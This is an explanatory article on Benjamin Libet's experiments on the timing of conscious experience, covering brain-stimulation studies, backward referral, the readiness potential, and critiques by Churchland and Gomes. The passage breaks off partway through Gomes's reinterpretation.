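# The half-second delay of conscious experience: the experiments and the dispute over what they show

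## What the half-second claim says and how experience is timed

The half-second delay of conscious experience is the proposal that people become conscious of events, and of their own decisions, only after the brain has worked on them for several hundred milliseconds. It comes from the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet (1916–2007), who worked from the 1960s with awake neurosurgical patients in San Francisco and later with healthy students. The psychologist Susan Blackmore also calls it "Libet's delay" in *Half a second to stop being wicked*, her review of his book in Times Higher Education. Most of the evidence concerns two very small events, a touch on the hand and a spontaneous finger movement.

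About 15 milliseconds after a brief pulse to the hand, a first electrical response appears in somatosensory cortex, the strip of brain that receives signals from the skin. In *Subjective Referral of the Timing for a Conscious Sensory Experience*, Libet, Wright and colleagues (1979) held that the person feels nothing yet, because brain activity must continue for up to about half a second before it reaches "neuronal adequacy", their name for the state that a conscious sensation requires. They took the figure from experiments in which they stimulated patients' brains directly. Since touches do not seem to arrive half a second late, they also proposed that the brain automatically dates the feeling back to about the time of that first cortical response.

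In the finger experiment, the person sits with a hand at rest and flexes it whenever they feel like it. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) found that when people described their movements as unplanned, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity began on average about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The same people reported that they first became aware of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet concluded that the brain had begun the movement before the person was aware of wanting to make it.

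"Half a second" is a loose label for the finger-movement result, in which the reported urge to move followed the brain activity by about 350 milliseconds on average and still came before the movement. The urge is also late in a different sense from the feeling of touch, because it lags behind activity in the person's own brain rather than an event on the skin.

### Lateness, backdating and assembly

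Discussions of Libet often conflate three claims. The first, lateness, is that a conscious experience occurs a substantial time after the event, or after the brain activity that leads to it. The second, backdating, is that the experience seems to occur earlier than it does, so it does not seem late. The third, assembly, is that the brain constructs a person's experience, including the sense of being the one who decides, partly from what happened afterwards.

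Experience can be backdated only if it is late, because an experience that arose at once would have no delay to correct for. But it could be late without being backdated. If all experiences lagged by exactly 500 milliseconds, their relative timing would stay the same and nobody would notice the delay. Backdating is needed only if the delays differ, and Libet and colleagues thought they did, since weaker electrical stimuli have to go on for longer before they produce a sensation. A faint touch and a firm one at the same instant should then seem to happen at slightly different times. They don't, which Libet took as evidence for backdating, but one would also expect this if there were no long delay.

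Assembly requires only that an experience stay open to revision for some time, which could be much shorter than half a second. The psychologist Adam Bear, in a remark at the top of Why Evolution Is True's *Bear and Bloom* (2016), connects it to a *slight* lag, during which events that the brain has registered but the person is not yet aware of can change what the person thinks came before them. Applied to decisions, this idea goes well beyond Libet's finger experiment, because an urge can follow the start of brain activity without the brain having made it up after the movement.

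The Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders brought the delay to a general readership in *The User Illusion* (1991, in English 1998). The title is a software designers' term for the folders and desktop on a computer screen, which help the user without resembling anything inside the machine. Nørretranders thinks the conscious picture of the world is like that. He separates the "I", the conscious self, from the "me", the whole person. The "me" starts a movement and the "I" learns of it afterwards. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 241*, the host suggests that people live about half a second behind real time. Nørretranders agrees, but says that only our conception of an action lags, not the action itself. As a boy in goal, he would find himself in mid-air before he realised that anyone had taken a shot. He also places the conscious decision half a second before the movement, halfway through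 a one-second run-up, whereas Libet reported 200 milliseconds.

Distinguishing the claims requires two quantities. The *time of an experience* is the clock time at which a conscious experience occurs. *Experienced time* is when the event seems to the person to have happened. Suppose a touch lands at 0 milliseconds and Libet is right about both lateness and backdating. Suppose also that the person has another sensation, which becomes conscious at 400 milliseconds and which the brain does not backdate.

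| Sensation | Time of the experience | Experienced time |
|---|---|---|
| Touch at 0 ms, dated back | 500 ms | 15 ms |
| Other sensation, not dated back | 400 ms | 400 ms |

The person has the other experience 100 milliseconds before the experience of touch, and yet says that the touch came first.

This is not a paradox. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne compare it to sending letters before the telegraph. British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, about two weeks after a peace treaty was signed in Belgium. Suppose that news of the battle reaches Calcutta on day 35 and news of the treaty on day 40. The commander there learns of the battle first, but he can tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. The date on a message is separate from the date it arrives. Dennett and Kinsbourne doubt, however,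 that an experience has one exact moment of arrival at the scale of fractions of a second. If they are right, the middle column of the table has no precise entries.

### Nerves, electrodes and averages

Part of any delay is the time a signal takes to reach the brain. Nerve fibres carry signals as brief electrical impulses, which travel close to a metre from the hand to the brain. They take 15 milliseconds, including relays, which is an average of very roughly 60 metres a second. Signals from the toes take longer than signals from the forehead, so simultaneous touches on different parts of the body reach the brain at different times. But 15 milliseconds is only 3 per cent of half a second, so nearly all of the delay that Libet proposed comes after the signal has arrived.

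To see what happens after the signal arrives, researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltage changes that large groups of neurons produce together. EEG can time this activity to within milliseconds but locates it only roughly. The bigger difficulty is that the response to one touch is tiny compared with the rest of the brain's activity.

Averaging separates the response from background activity. The experimenter repeats the same stimulus many times, lines up the recordings at the moment of the stimulus, and takes the mean. If each recording is the response plus unrelated background activity, the response remains while the background shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the number of repetitions. Libet and colleagues usually averaged the responses to 256 skin pulses, which cuts the background to a sixteenth. They recorded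 from electrodes on the surface of the cortex, where signals are clearer than on the scalp. The averaged curve is called an *evoked potential*. Its earliest part, the primary evoked potential, appears at about 15 milliseconds in a small patch of cortex. The parts after the first 100 to 150 milliseconds spread more widely and vary more in shape.

No stimulus triggers a spontaneous movement, so researchers align the recordings at the movement itself and average the activity before it, a procedure called back-averaging. In the 1983 experiment, electrodes over the forearm muscle provided the zero point, and a computer averaged the brain activity across 40 movements, including the 1.4 seconds before each. The average shows a slow negative drift called the readiness potential.

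An averaged curve can begin 550 milliseconds before movement even if no single movement had a drift that began exactly then. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that only the average over a whole series was meaningful, so they could not compare the start of brain activity with the reported urge for each movement. Back-averaging also includes only brain activity that ended in a movement, so the curve leaves out similar activity that no movement followed.

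### Why a reaction time does not settle the matter

Asking people to press a button the moment they notice something doesn't show when they became conscious of it. In a lecture, the biologist Deric Bownds gives about 200 milliseconds as the delay between a light and the press. This is less than half a second, but it doesn't refute the half-second claim, because the press shows only that a signal got from the eye to the finger. The person may have become conscious of the light before, during or after the press. Libet's group set reaction times aside in 1979 for this reason.

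There is decent evidence that people can respond to a change before they are aware of it. Castiello (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, had people reach for an object that sometimes changed position and call out when they noticed the change. Their hands corrected course before they called out. They took just as long to call out when they were not reaching, so reaching did not cause the delay. Inferring late awareness from this result means treating the call as the sign of awareness, but calling out is also a movement, so some of the gap must be the time it takes to start speaking.

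*Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) describes another experiment, by Sanford, that avoids that problem by timing the same sounds in two ways. Listeners heard sounds of 62 to 78 decibels over 60-decibel background noise. In one test they released a key as soon as they heard the sound, and in the other they set a pointer on a dial to show when it had occurred. Both times came earlier for louder sounds, but the key-release time shifted more. Some of the advantage of a loud sound therefore seems to come from starting the response faster after the person has detected the sound.

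*Neural Correlates of the Time Marker for the Perception of Event Timing* (2016) offers a model of how this could work. Neural evidence for an event builds up until it reaches a lower threshold, which fixes when the event seems to have begun, and then a higher one, which triggers a response. One of the experiments also showed that people can see what something is and have little idea when it began. They could tell whether a display was moving up or down when about 5 per cent of the motion was coherent, but they needed about 15 per cent to judge whether the motion had started at the same time as a beep.

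### Order judgements, clocks and probes

That leaves three ways of getting at the time of an experience, and each buys its answer with an assumption.

To time sensations of touch, Libet and colleagues delivered two stimuli, usually either together or 200 milliseconds apart, in a random sequence, and asked the patient which sensation had begun first or whether they had begun together. The order alone doesn't show when either sensation began, so the method needs a reference sensation that could not have begun before a known moment. They produced one by stimulating the cortex with a train of electrical pulses. Trains below a minimum duration produced no feeling, so they reasoned that the feeling could not start until the train had run for that long.

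Order judgements measure experienced time, meaning when events seem to happen. Inferring when the experiences themselves occurred requires an assumption about how the two times are related, in this case that people report the order in which their experiences occurred. The table above shows how backdating would make that assumption false.

Scharlau (2008), in *Temporal processes in prime–mask interaction*, notes that apparent reversals of order might come from a bias towards naming one of the two stimuli, without any change in what people perceived. Matthews, Welch and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneity and Temporal Order Judgments Exhibit Distinct Reaction Times and Training Effects*, showed people identical displays and asked either whether two targets were simultaneous or which came first. The two questions produced different patterns of reaction time, with faster answers about simultaneity,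 so the answers probably did not both come straight from a single internal record of arrival times.

To time decisions, Libet used a spot of light that circled a small round screen once every 2.56 seconds. The dial around it was marked like a clock face, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. The person kept their eyes on the centre, moved when they felt like it, and afterwards recalled where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. This reported time is called W.

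Han and colleagues break a clock report into parts:

reported time = time of the event + delay before awareness + bias

Because the bias can be early or late, a reported time can precede the stimulus even though the delay is always positive. If a sound comes at 1,000 milliseconds, becomes conscious 80 milliseconds later, and the listener places the pointer 100 milliseconds too early, the reported time will be 980 milliseconds. The experimenter can measure the total error for a sound, but an urge has no independently known time to check the report against, as Libet's group conceded. As a control, they had people time skin pulses on the same clock, which helps only if an urge and a skin pulse take equally long to become conscious and are reported with the same bias.

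Libet's two lines of work are also in tension. He took the felt time of a touch to be much earlier than the experience of it, but the felt time of an urge to be roughly when the urge occurred. This different treatment may be fair, since an urge has no primary evoked potential for the brain to date it back to. But it is still an assumption, and the 350-millisecond gap depends on it.

The method of timing experience against a clock is much older than this dispute. Eighteenth-century astronomers timed a star's passage across a line in the telescope by the "eye and ear" method, watching the star while listening to the beats of a clock. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because his times did not match those of the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne. The Prussian astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel later showed that even well-trained observers differ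 by a constant amount, which became known as the "personal equation". Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the psychology laboratory at Leipzig, studied the problem in what he called the complication experiment, in which observers watched a pointer move round a dial and reported where it had been when they heard a sound. According to Han and colleagues, Wundt did not regard these reports as faithful readings of the dial, because he thought the observer's attention helped to produce them.

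In the remaining method, probing, the experimenter asks people what they are aware of at a chosen interval after a stimulus, or while a decision may be forming. Repeating this at different intervals places the start of the experience between the latest probe at which people report nothing and the earliest at which they report it. People don't have to judge when the experience occurred, so backdating cannot distort the answer in the same way.

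Probing someone's experience assumes that the experience existed before the question and was not created by it. Dennett and Kinsbourne reject this assumption. They argue that an early probe disrupts normal processing, that a late one collects an account the person has already reworked, and that no probe time gives the true version. A tone used as a probe might also draw someone's attention to a faint urge that would otherwise have passed unnoticed. The tone has to become conscious too, so if sensations really are half a second late, a probe at 300 milliseconds may get an answer about the person's state at 800.

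## Brain stimulation, the half-second figure and backdating, 1964 to 1991

Libet got the chance to study conscious sensation in the late 1950s, when Bertram Feinstein, a neurosurgeon at Mount Zion Hospital in San Francisco, invited him to use a new operating room. Feinstein was already putting electrodes into people's brains, and he was equipping the room for electrical recording as well as treatment. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Libet describes accepting as a risk to his career. Many psychologists and philosophers thought private experience was not a subject for science, and as late as 1977 a leading neurophysiologist advised him, as a friend, to give up the research.

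Surgeons such as Wilder Penfield had already mapped where on the cortex an electric current makes people feel something. Libet wanted to know what the neurons there have to do to produce the feeling. He studied simple bodily sensations because emotion was unlikely to distort people's reports of them and he could check the reports by changing the stimulus. As Libet, Alberts and colleagues (1972) explain in *Cortical and thalamic activation in conscious sensory experience*, they compared stimuli just strong enough to feel with stimuli just too weak, hoping that whatever differed in the brain would be specific to awareness. Being awake and paying attention, for example, are common to both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

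Most of the patients had Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder, and others had chronic pain that had resisted treatment. They were awake and had agreed to take part. Feinstein's team slid a flat plastic strip carrying five or seven wires through a hole the surgeon had already drilled for the treatment, and under the membrane that covers the brain. Each wire was bare for about a millimetre. When a weak current reached the right spot on the somatosensory cortex, the patient felt something in the hand or arm on the opposite side of the body, and nothing in the head.

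### How long the current has to last

Libet, Alberts and colleagues, in *Production of Threshold Levels of Conscious Sensation by Electrical Stimulation* (1964, reprinted in 1993), varied the strength of the current, the number of pulses per second and the length of the pulse train. According to Gomes's critical review of Libet's work, *The Timing of Conscious Experience* (1998), the train had to last between half a second and a second for patients to feel anything at liminal intensity (the weakest current that can produce a sensation, however long the train) and more than 15 pulses a second. When the experimenters shortened the train by 10 to 20 per cent, patients were certain that they felt nothing.

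With a stronger current, a shorter train of pulses was enough to produce a sensation. Libet later thought the minimum was about 100 milliseconds for the strongest currents, though he said nobody had firmly established this. A longer train could not make up for a current below liminal intensity, which produced no sensation even if it continued for five seconds or more.

The required duration also depended on pulse rate. At 8 pulses a second, a train at liminal intensity had to last 5 to 10 seconds, or 40 to 80 pulses. Half a second at 60 pulses a second, the rate the group usually used later, contains only 30. The threshold was therefore not a fixed number of pulses, presumably because much of the effect of each pulse at the slower rate had faded before the next arrived. Nobody supposes that ordinary touch takes ten seconds to become conscious, so anyone who uses the half-second trains as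 a guide to normal sensation needs to explain why they are a better guide than the slower ones.

Once a sensation had begun, a longer train of pulses made it last longer but did not make it stronger. But in motor cortex, the neighbouring strip that controls movement, even a weak current that produces a movement makes it keep growing as the train continues.

People can usually feel a single pulse on the skin. When Libet's group made the skin pulses as weak as they could, people needed two to four of them at 30 a second, which takes 33 to 100 milliseconds. This seems strange at first, because an electrode on the cortex bypasses the nerve pathway from the hand but has to run several times as long as an electrode on the hand.

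One explanation is that a current applied to the surface of the cortex stimulates the brain less efficiently than nerves do. Libet instead proposed that a single touch sets off prolonged activity in the brain, which the experimenter has to supply pulse by pulse when stimulating the cortex directly. On this view, consciousness requires a half-second of activity even when the sensation comes from a touch.

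### From the cortex to an ordinary touch

Signals from the skin travel up the medial lemniscus, a bundle of nerve fibres, to the thalamus, deep in the brain, which relays them to the cortex. Some of Feinstein's patients had electrodes in these places, where a weak current also had to continue for a long time. In the thalamus, the minimum train duration at liminal intensity ranged from 300 milliseconds to 2 seconds. This made it harder to attribute the requirement to some oddity of stimulating the cortex from outside, although stimulating the thalamus also differs from touching the skin.

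Libet's group then studied how the cortex responds to touch. They reported in *Science* in 1967 that skin pulses well below the threshold of sensation still evoked a response there. According to Gomes, this response resembled the early part of the response to a pulse that people could feel, but it was smaller and lacked the later parts.

To test whether the early response was just too small to produce a sensation, the group sent single pulses into the thalamus at up to 20 times liminal intensity. These evoked a very large primary response, sometimes larger than the response to a clearly felt skin pulse, but the patients felt nothing. However, the 1964 paper seems to mention sensations from single thalamic pulses. If the 1967 result is right, the primary evoked potential is not sufficient for a sensation at any size, and something else has to happen after it.

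The later components of the evoked potential were the obvious candidate for the activity that produces the sensation. They could last 500 milliseconds or more after a single skin pulse, about as long as the trains of pulses needed to produce a sensation by stimulating the cortex. But the match in length is only suggestive. A component that lasts half a second might produce the sensation throughout, or the sensation might begin early and the rest of the component might reflect memory or attention.

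Libet needed evidence that a touch was still not conscious some time after it had reached the cortex, so he tried to block the sensation during that time. The experimenters gave a skin pulse at the threshold of sensation, waited, and then delivered a pulse train to the cortex through a disc a centimetre wide. They placed the skin pulse where the patient felt the cortical train. The train could stop most patients from feeling the touch even when it began 125 to 200 milliseconds after the skin pulse. In one patient it worked after 500 milliseconds. At longer intervals, or with a stronger skin pulse, the patient felt both stimuli in the order they came.

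This is called backward masking. If a later event can prevent an experience, the experience presumably had not yet happened. A single cortical pulse masked nothing, and masking required a train of pulses lasting about 100 milliseconds. If the train took effect only at its end, then in most patients a touch could still be masked 225 to 300 milliseconds after it was delivered. That is a substantial delay, but apart from the one exceptional patient it is closer to a quarter of a second than a half, and it applies only to very faint touches. Libet's group never published a full report of the masking experiments, and its papers differ on details such as the strength of the cortical current.

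With a smaller electrode, a wire a millimetre across, the cortical train sometimes had the opposite effect and made an earlier touch feel stronger. Patients received two identical skin pulses five seconds apart, with a cortical train after the second, and tended to say that the second felt stronger. The effect was greatest when the train followed the pulse by 25 to 400 milliseconds, and it sometimes appeared at 500 milliseconds or more. This looks like better support for the half-second figure, but the task was hard, and even without a cortical train patients failed to judge the two pulses equal in 35 per cent of trials. They also had to compare a fresh sensation with one from five seconds before, and the train may have affected the comparison instead of the sensation.

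By the early 1970s, Libet had direct evidence about electrical stimulation of the brain, but his conclusion about touch was an inference based mainly on masking and enhancement. It was a reasonable hypothesis, with an obvious consequence that he could test.

### Six patients who felt the touch too early

If a touch takes half a second to become conscious, a patient should feel it after the sensation produced by a train of pulses to the cortex that started well before the touch. Libet and colleagues tested this in the first part of their 1979 paper. They applied the train at liminal intensity, so that it needed about 500 milliseconds to produce a sensation. At some point after the train began, they gave a single pulse to the skin, just above threshold. The patient then said which sensation had started first.

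The cortical sensation cannot begin until 500 milliseconds into the train. If a touch also needs 500 milliseconds to become conscious, a skin pulse at 200 milliseconds should become conscious at 700, and the patient should feel the cortical stimulus first. A skin pulse at 400 milliseconds should become conscious at 900, even longer after the cortical sensation.

But the patients mostly reported feeling the touch first, even when the skin pulse came 400 to 500 milliseconds after the train had begun, almost at the end of the minimum duration. Only six patients took part, five of them during surgery under local anaesthetic, which left time for few trials. The sixth was an amputee with implanted electrodes. The paper pools their reports without giving a breakdown, but describes the results as consistent across patients.

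Libet and colleagues considered two explanations. The long delay might apply to electrical stimulation of the cortex but not to touch, in which case people feel a touch almost at once. Or the touch might become conscious late but seem to the person to have happened earlier.

The simpler explanation is that people become conscious of a touch quickly. Libet rejected it because of earlier evidence, mainly the masking experiments, in which a train of pulses to the cortex abolished the sensation of a touch that, on this explanation, should already have been conscious. He then had to explain why people would experience a touch as occurring before they became conscious of it, but would not do so with a sensation produced by stimulating the cortex.

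Libet found that a pulse to the skin produces a primary evoked potential, whereas a weak current applied to the surface of the cortex produces a different electrical response. He proposed that the primary evoked potential serves as a "time marker", to which the brain refers the experience back once activity has reached neuronal adequacy. A train of cortical pulses produces no such marker, so the resulting sensation seems to begin when it actually begins.

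Libet introduced this hypothesis, called backward referral, to reconcile the half-second delay with a result that appeared to contradict it, so the same result could not count as strong evidence for the hypothesis. There were other possible explanations, including a further delay after the end of the cortical train, which Gomes later proposed. But backward referral also led to a new and rather odd prediction.

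### The prediction about the medial lemniscus

Patients feel stimulation of the medial lemniscus, like stimulation of the cortex, only after a long train of pulses. But the signal travels up the normal touch pathway, as a signal from the skin does, so every pulse, including the first, evokes a primary response in the cortex. If Libet was right, a sensation from the lemniscus should therefore be as late as one from the cortex but seem to begin with the first pulse.

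The experimenters raised the current in both places until the shortest train that produced a sensation lasted about 200 milliseconds. They did this because, with currents barely strong enough to be felt, patients tended to stop feeling the brain stimulus when it came repeatedly alongside a touch. A stimulus counted as requiring 200 milliseconds only if the patient felt nothing at 150. The trains in the timing tests were longer, usually 500 or 600 milliseconds, to give the patient a clear sensation to judge, but the sensation still could not begin during the first 200.

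If the skin pulse comes at 0 milliseconds and seems to come at about 15, then on Libet's hypothesis the brain stimulus should seem to begin at these times.

| Brain train starts | Cortical sensation seems to start | Expected report | Lemniscus sensation seems to start | Expected report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms before touch | 0 ms | Together, or touch first | About −200 ms | Lemniscus first |
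| With touch | 200 ms | Touch first | About 0 ms | Together |
| 200 ms after touch | 400 ms | Touch first | About 200 ms | Touch first |

Only the first two rows help to test for backdating, because in the last row the patient should feel the touch first with or without it. If there were no backdating, and sensations seemed to start when the train became long enough, the lemniscus column should look like the cortical one.

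This was a better test than the original race, whose result a sceptic could explain by saying that touch is fast and cortical stimulation slow. Stimulation of the lemniscus is also slow, in that it needs a long train of pulses to produce a sensation. If patients felt it as though it were fast, the sceptic would have to explain how they could date a sensation to a moment when the stimulus had not yet gone on long enough to produce it.

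### How the patients timed it

Each trial began with the word "ready" and a tone, and the stimuli followed 600 milliseconds after the tone. Neither the patient nor the observer in the room knew the interval between the stimuli, which an operator set from a control booth. Patients first practised with 15 to 25 pairs of skin stimuli and learned whether they had judged the order correctly, but they got no feedback on pairs that included a brain stimulus. The experimenters discouraged guessing and repeated a trial if the patient could not say what the order had been.

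They compared each patient's reports about a touch and a brain stimulus with the same person's reports about two touches. From each set they estimated a "mean shift", roughly how many milliseconds one stimulus would have to move for the reports to centre on simultaneity. They used the difference between the two shifts to estimate how late the brain stimulus seemed. To check the method, they secretly delayed the pulses to one hand by 33 milliseconds in three healthy volunteers, and recovered a shift not far from 33 in all three. Almost all the patients could put two touches in order when the touches were 200 milliseconds apart, but some could not at 100 milliseconds.

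The best lemniscus data came from two men, H.S. and G.S. Both had permanent electrodes to treat pain, which was by then under control, and each came back for two days of testing two to four years after the operation. When the lemniscus train began 200 or 250 milliseconds before the touch, they said in most or all of their reports that the lemniscus sensation came first, just as they did for the earlier of two touches. The estimated delays were small, and most were slightly negative, which would mean the lemniscus sensation seemed a little early. The 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded a delay of 200 milliseconds.

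The result is clear for those two men. Libet and colleagues also describe earlier sessions with both of them, preliminary work with four other patients, and sessions with two more who had permanent electrodes in the lemniscus. They say the findings agreed with this result when conditions were at least partly adequate. It is hard to give these findings much weight, because the people judging which sessions were adequate knew what the hypothesis predicted.

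The cortical results were less consistent. The clearest came from J.W., a patient with Parkinson's disease. When the cortical train and the touch began together, he mostly felt the touch first. When the train began 300 milliseconds earlier, he mostly said that they had started together, and when it began 400 milliseconds earlier, he mostly felt the cortical stimulus first. His estimated delay was close to his minimum train duration of 200 milliseconds. Another patient, C.J., had a delay longer than his minimum of 300 milliseconds. A third, M.T., had an estimated delay of only 95 milliseconds, although his minimum was 200 to 300.

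All three delays were in the predicted direction, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. But 95 milliseconds is less than half of what the hypothesis requires. Libet and colleagues point out that M.T. was unusually observant and described a "hunch" that something was building up before he felt it. They suggest that he may have timed the hunch. If so, it is no longer obvious what the other patients were timing.

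The group acknowledged another weakness. Sensations from brain stimulation began less sharply than touches and often spread across the skin, and people may judge that a vague sensation began later than it did. Such an error would make sensations from the lemniscus seem delayed, which Libet predicted they would not be, so the absence of a delay there is stronger evidence for his prediction. For the cortex, the error would produce some of the delay that he predicted. The touches in the cortical experiments were also stronger than those in the lemniscus experiments, which might have made them seem earlier.

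The published tables also include no patient with figures for both the lemniscus and the cortex. The lemniscus figures come from two men with chronic pain, and the cortical figures from patients with movement disorders. The columns in the table above therefore differ in the patients tested as well as in the site stimulated.

### Alternating pulses and damaged pathways

All of these cortical results came from trains in which every pulse had the same polarity. In some patients, the experimenters reversed the polarity of each successive pulse to reduce the risk of damaging the tissue. With these trains, patients mostly said "together" whatever the interval, so the delay disappeared from their reports. C.J. received both kinds of train, so differences between patients alone could not explain the change.

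Libet's explanation was that pulses of the usual polarity excite fibres near the surface of the cortex, while pulses of the opposite polarity should reach deeper and might excite some of the fibres that bring signals up from the thalamus. An alternating train would then combine a weak time marker with ordinary cortical stimulation, and the patient would be confused about when the sensation began. This explanation is compatible with backward referral, and Libet and colleagues counted it as indirect support. But they worked it out after seeing the results, and many other hypotheses could also account for the patient's confusion. A few attempts to test the idea, by adding a pulse or two of the opposite polarity just before a normal train, were inconclusive.

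A much better experiment would have separated the time marker from the sensation completely, but Libet's group could not do it. One strong pulse to the lemniscus evokes a large primary response in the cortex without any sensation. Delivered at the start of a train of pulses to the cortex, it should act purely as a time marker and make the sensation produced by the train seem to begin up to half a second earlier. But this required one electrode in the lemniscus and another over exactly the patch of cortex that received its signals, in the same patient, and medical treatment rarely called for both.

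Damage to the touch pathway offered another test of the hypothesis. Without a time marker, the brain would have nothing to refer a touch back to, so the touch should feel late. H.S. and G.S. both had slightly reduced sensation on one side, and touches there seemed to come a few tens of milliseconds late. Libet's group had also begun to look for people with much more severe loss from a stroke. In the first suitable patient, a touch on the affected side seemed to come 200 to 400 milliseconds later than one on the healthy side. This is about what the hypothesis predicts, but it is a result from one patient, and a damaged pathway might simply take longer to produce a sensation.

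The neuroscientist Donald MacKay suggested to Libet that the backdating might happen only when people report what they felt. The experience would be late and at first seem late, but in looking back the person would misjudge its time because the brain relies on its record of the primary response. Libet and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule this out. Their main objection was that if late experiences at first seemed late, people should notice a lag between a faint touch and a firm one delivered at the same instant, and they don't. This assumes that people would notice such a lag before they had to report it, which is hard to establish by asking them for reports.

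Very few researchers could repeat these experiments because, as Libet says, they required electrodes inside the skull. He mentions several confirmations that the cortex needs repeated pulses, but in 1998 Gomes knew of no other group that had tested the controversial claims about the timing of sensation.

### What backward referral does not require

The phrase "backwards in time" prompted some far-reaching interpretations. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, who believed that the mind is separate from the brain, took backward referral as a sign that the mind is independent of physical processes. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose considered a possible link between backward referral and a reversal of physical time.

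Libet's hypothesis of backward referral doesn't require anything to travel into the past. He and his colleagues compared it with the way people locate sensations. When a current stimulates the cortex, the patient feels it in the hand, but no one concludes that the feeling has travelled down the arm. A sensation can seem to be in a different place from the brain activity, and they thought it could also seem to occur at a different time.

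They thought that a difference in timing between an experience and its brain state raised "serious though not insurmountable difficulties" for the view that the two are identical. The difficulty goes away if the brain state and the experience occur together and only the experienced time is earlier. *Time and consciousness*, a philosophical article on Libet's antedating experiments, also concludes that the experiments are consistent with a physicalist view of the mind. However, Libet (1999) wrote in a short retrospective, *How does conscious experience arise?*, that subjective referrals have no known neural basis and "appear to be purely mental phenomena!"

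### Guessing correctly without feeling anything

Backward referral explains why a late experience would not seem late, but not what the brain can do with a stimulus before the experience occurs. Libet suspected that brief brain activity was enough to detect a stimulus unconsciously, and that the same activity became conscious if it lasted longer. He called this the "time-on" theory.

Libet could test it only after Feinstein had died, in 1978, and the Mount Zion laboratory had gone. Two other surgeons, Yoshio Hosobuchi and Nicholas Barbaro, had patients with electrodes permanently implanted in the thalamus to treat chronic pain. In *Control of the transition from sensory detection to sensory awareness in man*, Libet, Pearl and colleagues (1991) gave these patients trains of 72 pulses a second, lasting from 0 to 750 milliseconds. The current was weak enough that a train normally had to last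 about 400 milliseconds to produce a sensation.

On each trial, two lights marked two successive periods, and the stimulus came during one of them. The patient had to choose which, guessing if necessary, and then report whether they had felt anything. When the stimulus trains were too short to produce a sensation and patients said they had felt nothing, they still chose correctly more often than the half expected by chance. Their brains had evidently registered the stimulus and could use it to guide a choice.

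The train of pulses had to last almost 400 milliseconds longer to produce even a doubtful feeling that something had happened than to allow this unfelt detection. The strength of the pulses and the place of stimulation stayed the same, so Libet concluded that duration alone can turn an unconscious mental function into a conscious one.

Libet varied the duration of the pulse train, but a longer train also delivers more stimulation. An extra 400 milliseconds at 72 pulses a second adds about 29 pulses, so the brain might be adding up the input until it reaches some total. Libet argued against this. If only the total mattered, a very weak current should produce a sensation if it lasted long enough, and so should a single enormous pulse. But a current below liminal intensity has no effect however long it lasts, and a single pulse to the lemniscus produces no sensation even at 20 to 40 times liminal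 intensity. These results rule out a simple sum, though they would fit a process in which very weak pulses add nothing and strong ones add only up to a limit.

The experiment is good evidence that people can detect a stimulus without being aware of it. It is weaker evidence that awareness comes late, because the patients reported whether they felt something, not when they felt it. Inferring a delay requires assuming that the sensation begins when the train of pulses reaches its minimum duration, and that a normal touch needs a similar period of brain activity.

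Libet was willing to assume both, and by 1999 he was suggesting that all conscious mental functions might begin unconsciously and become conscious only if the activity persists. Speech, musical performance and fast reactions in sport would all start without awareness. The delay would also give the brain time to alter an experience before it became conscious, which he connected with Freud's idea of repression. Based on his group's 1983 experiment on finger movements, he thought the conscious urge to move also began unconsciously.

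## Re-readings of the stimulation data since 1981

Most of Libet's critics accepted the patients' reports but doubted his account of the delays behind them. They argued that other delays would produce the same reports without any backdating.

### Churchland's two proposals

The philosopher Patricia Churchland started the argument in 1981 by pointing out that a cortical sensation cannot begin before the pulse train reaches its minimum duration, but could begin some time afterwards. In her example, as Gomes reconstructs it, a touch takes 500 milliseconds to become conscious, while a cortical stimulus needs a 500-millisecond train and then another 300 milliseconds. A touch given 200 milliseconds into the train therefore becomes conscious 700 milliseconds after the train starts, and the cortical sensation at 800, so the patient is correct in reporting that the touch came first.

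With those numbers the idea fails for later touches. A touch at 400 milliseconds would become conscious at 900 milliseconds, after the cortical sensation, but patients still mostly felt the touch first. A longer wait after the train would remove this discrepancy. Libet replied the same year that the cortical sensation seemed late by about the minimum duration of the train, whatever that duration was, and that changing the current to the cortex could hardly change how long a touch takes to become conscious. Gomes answers that the time for a touch doesn't have to change. If the wait after the train is as long as the wait after a touch, the two cancel out, and the cortical sensation is late by only the minimum duration.

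The results from stimulating the medial lemniscus gave Libet a stronger reply. A train of pulses there had to last about 200 milliseconds to produce a sensation, but patients felt the sensation as though it had begun with the first pulse. This is harder to explain if the sensation is delayed until after the train ends.

Churchland then considered much shorter delays. Suppose a touch becomes conscious after 100 milliseconds, and a lemniscus train once it has lasted 200 milliseconds. If both start together, the patient feels the touch 100 milliseconds before the other sensation. But Libet's control tests had shown that patients were poor at ordering two touches 100 milliseconds apart, so they would often say the two sensations came together, as they did in the experiment.

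Churchland's explanation predicts the same pattern for both sites, with "together" most common when the touch comes 100 milliseconds after the train begins. Gomes points out that these reports clustered around 0 milliseconds for the lemniscus and 200 for the cortex. Her criticism therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two sites, which was Libet's main evidence for backdating. *Time and consciousness* presents her criticism as an unjustified reaction to people who saw backdating as a threat to the identity of mind and brain.

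### Measuring from the end of the train

Gomes kept Churchland's idea of a wait after the train, and thinks the train's minimum duration is the time needed to build an effective stimulus, not the time an experience takes to form. On this view, a train of pulses acts on the cortex much as it would on a muscle that twitches only after eleven pulses, 20 milliseconds apart, and does so 50 milliseconds after the eleventh. The twitch comes 250 milliseconds after the first pulse, but its delay is only 50 milliseconds, because it is a response to the eleventh pulse and the first ten only prepared the muscle.

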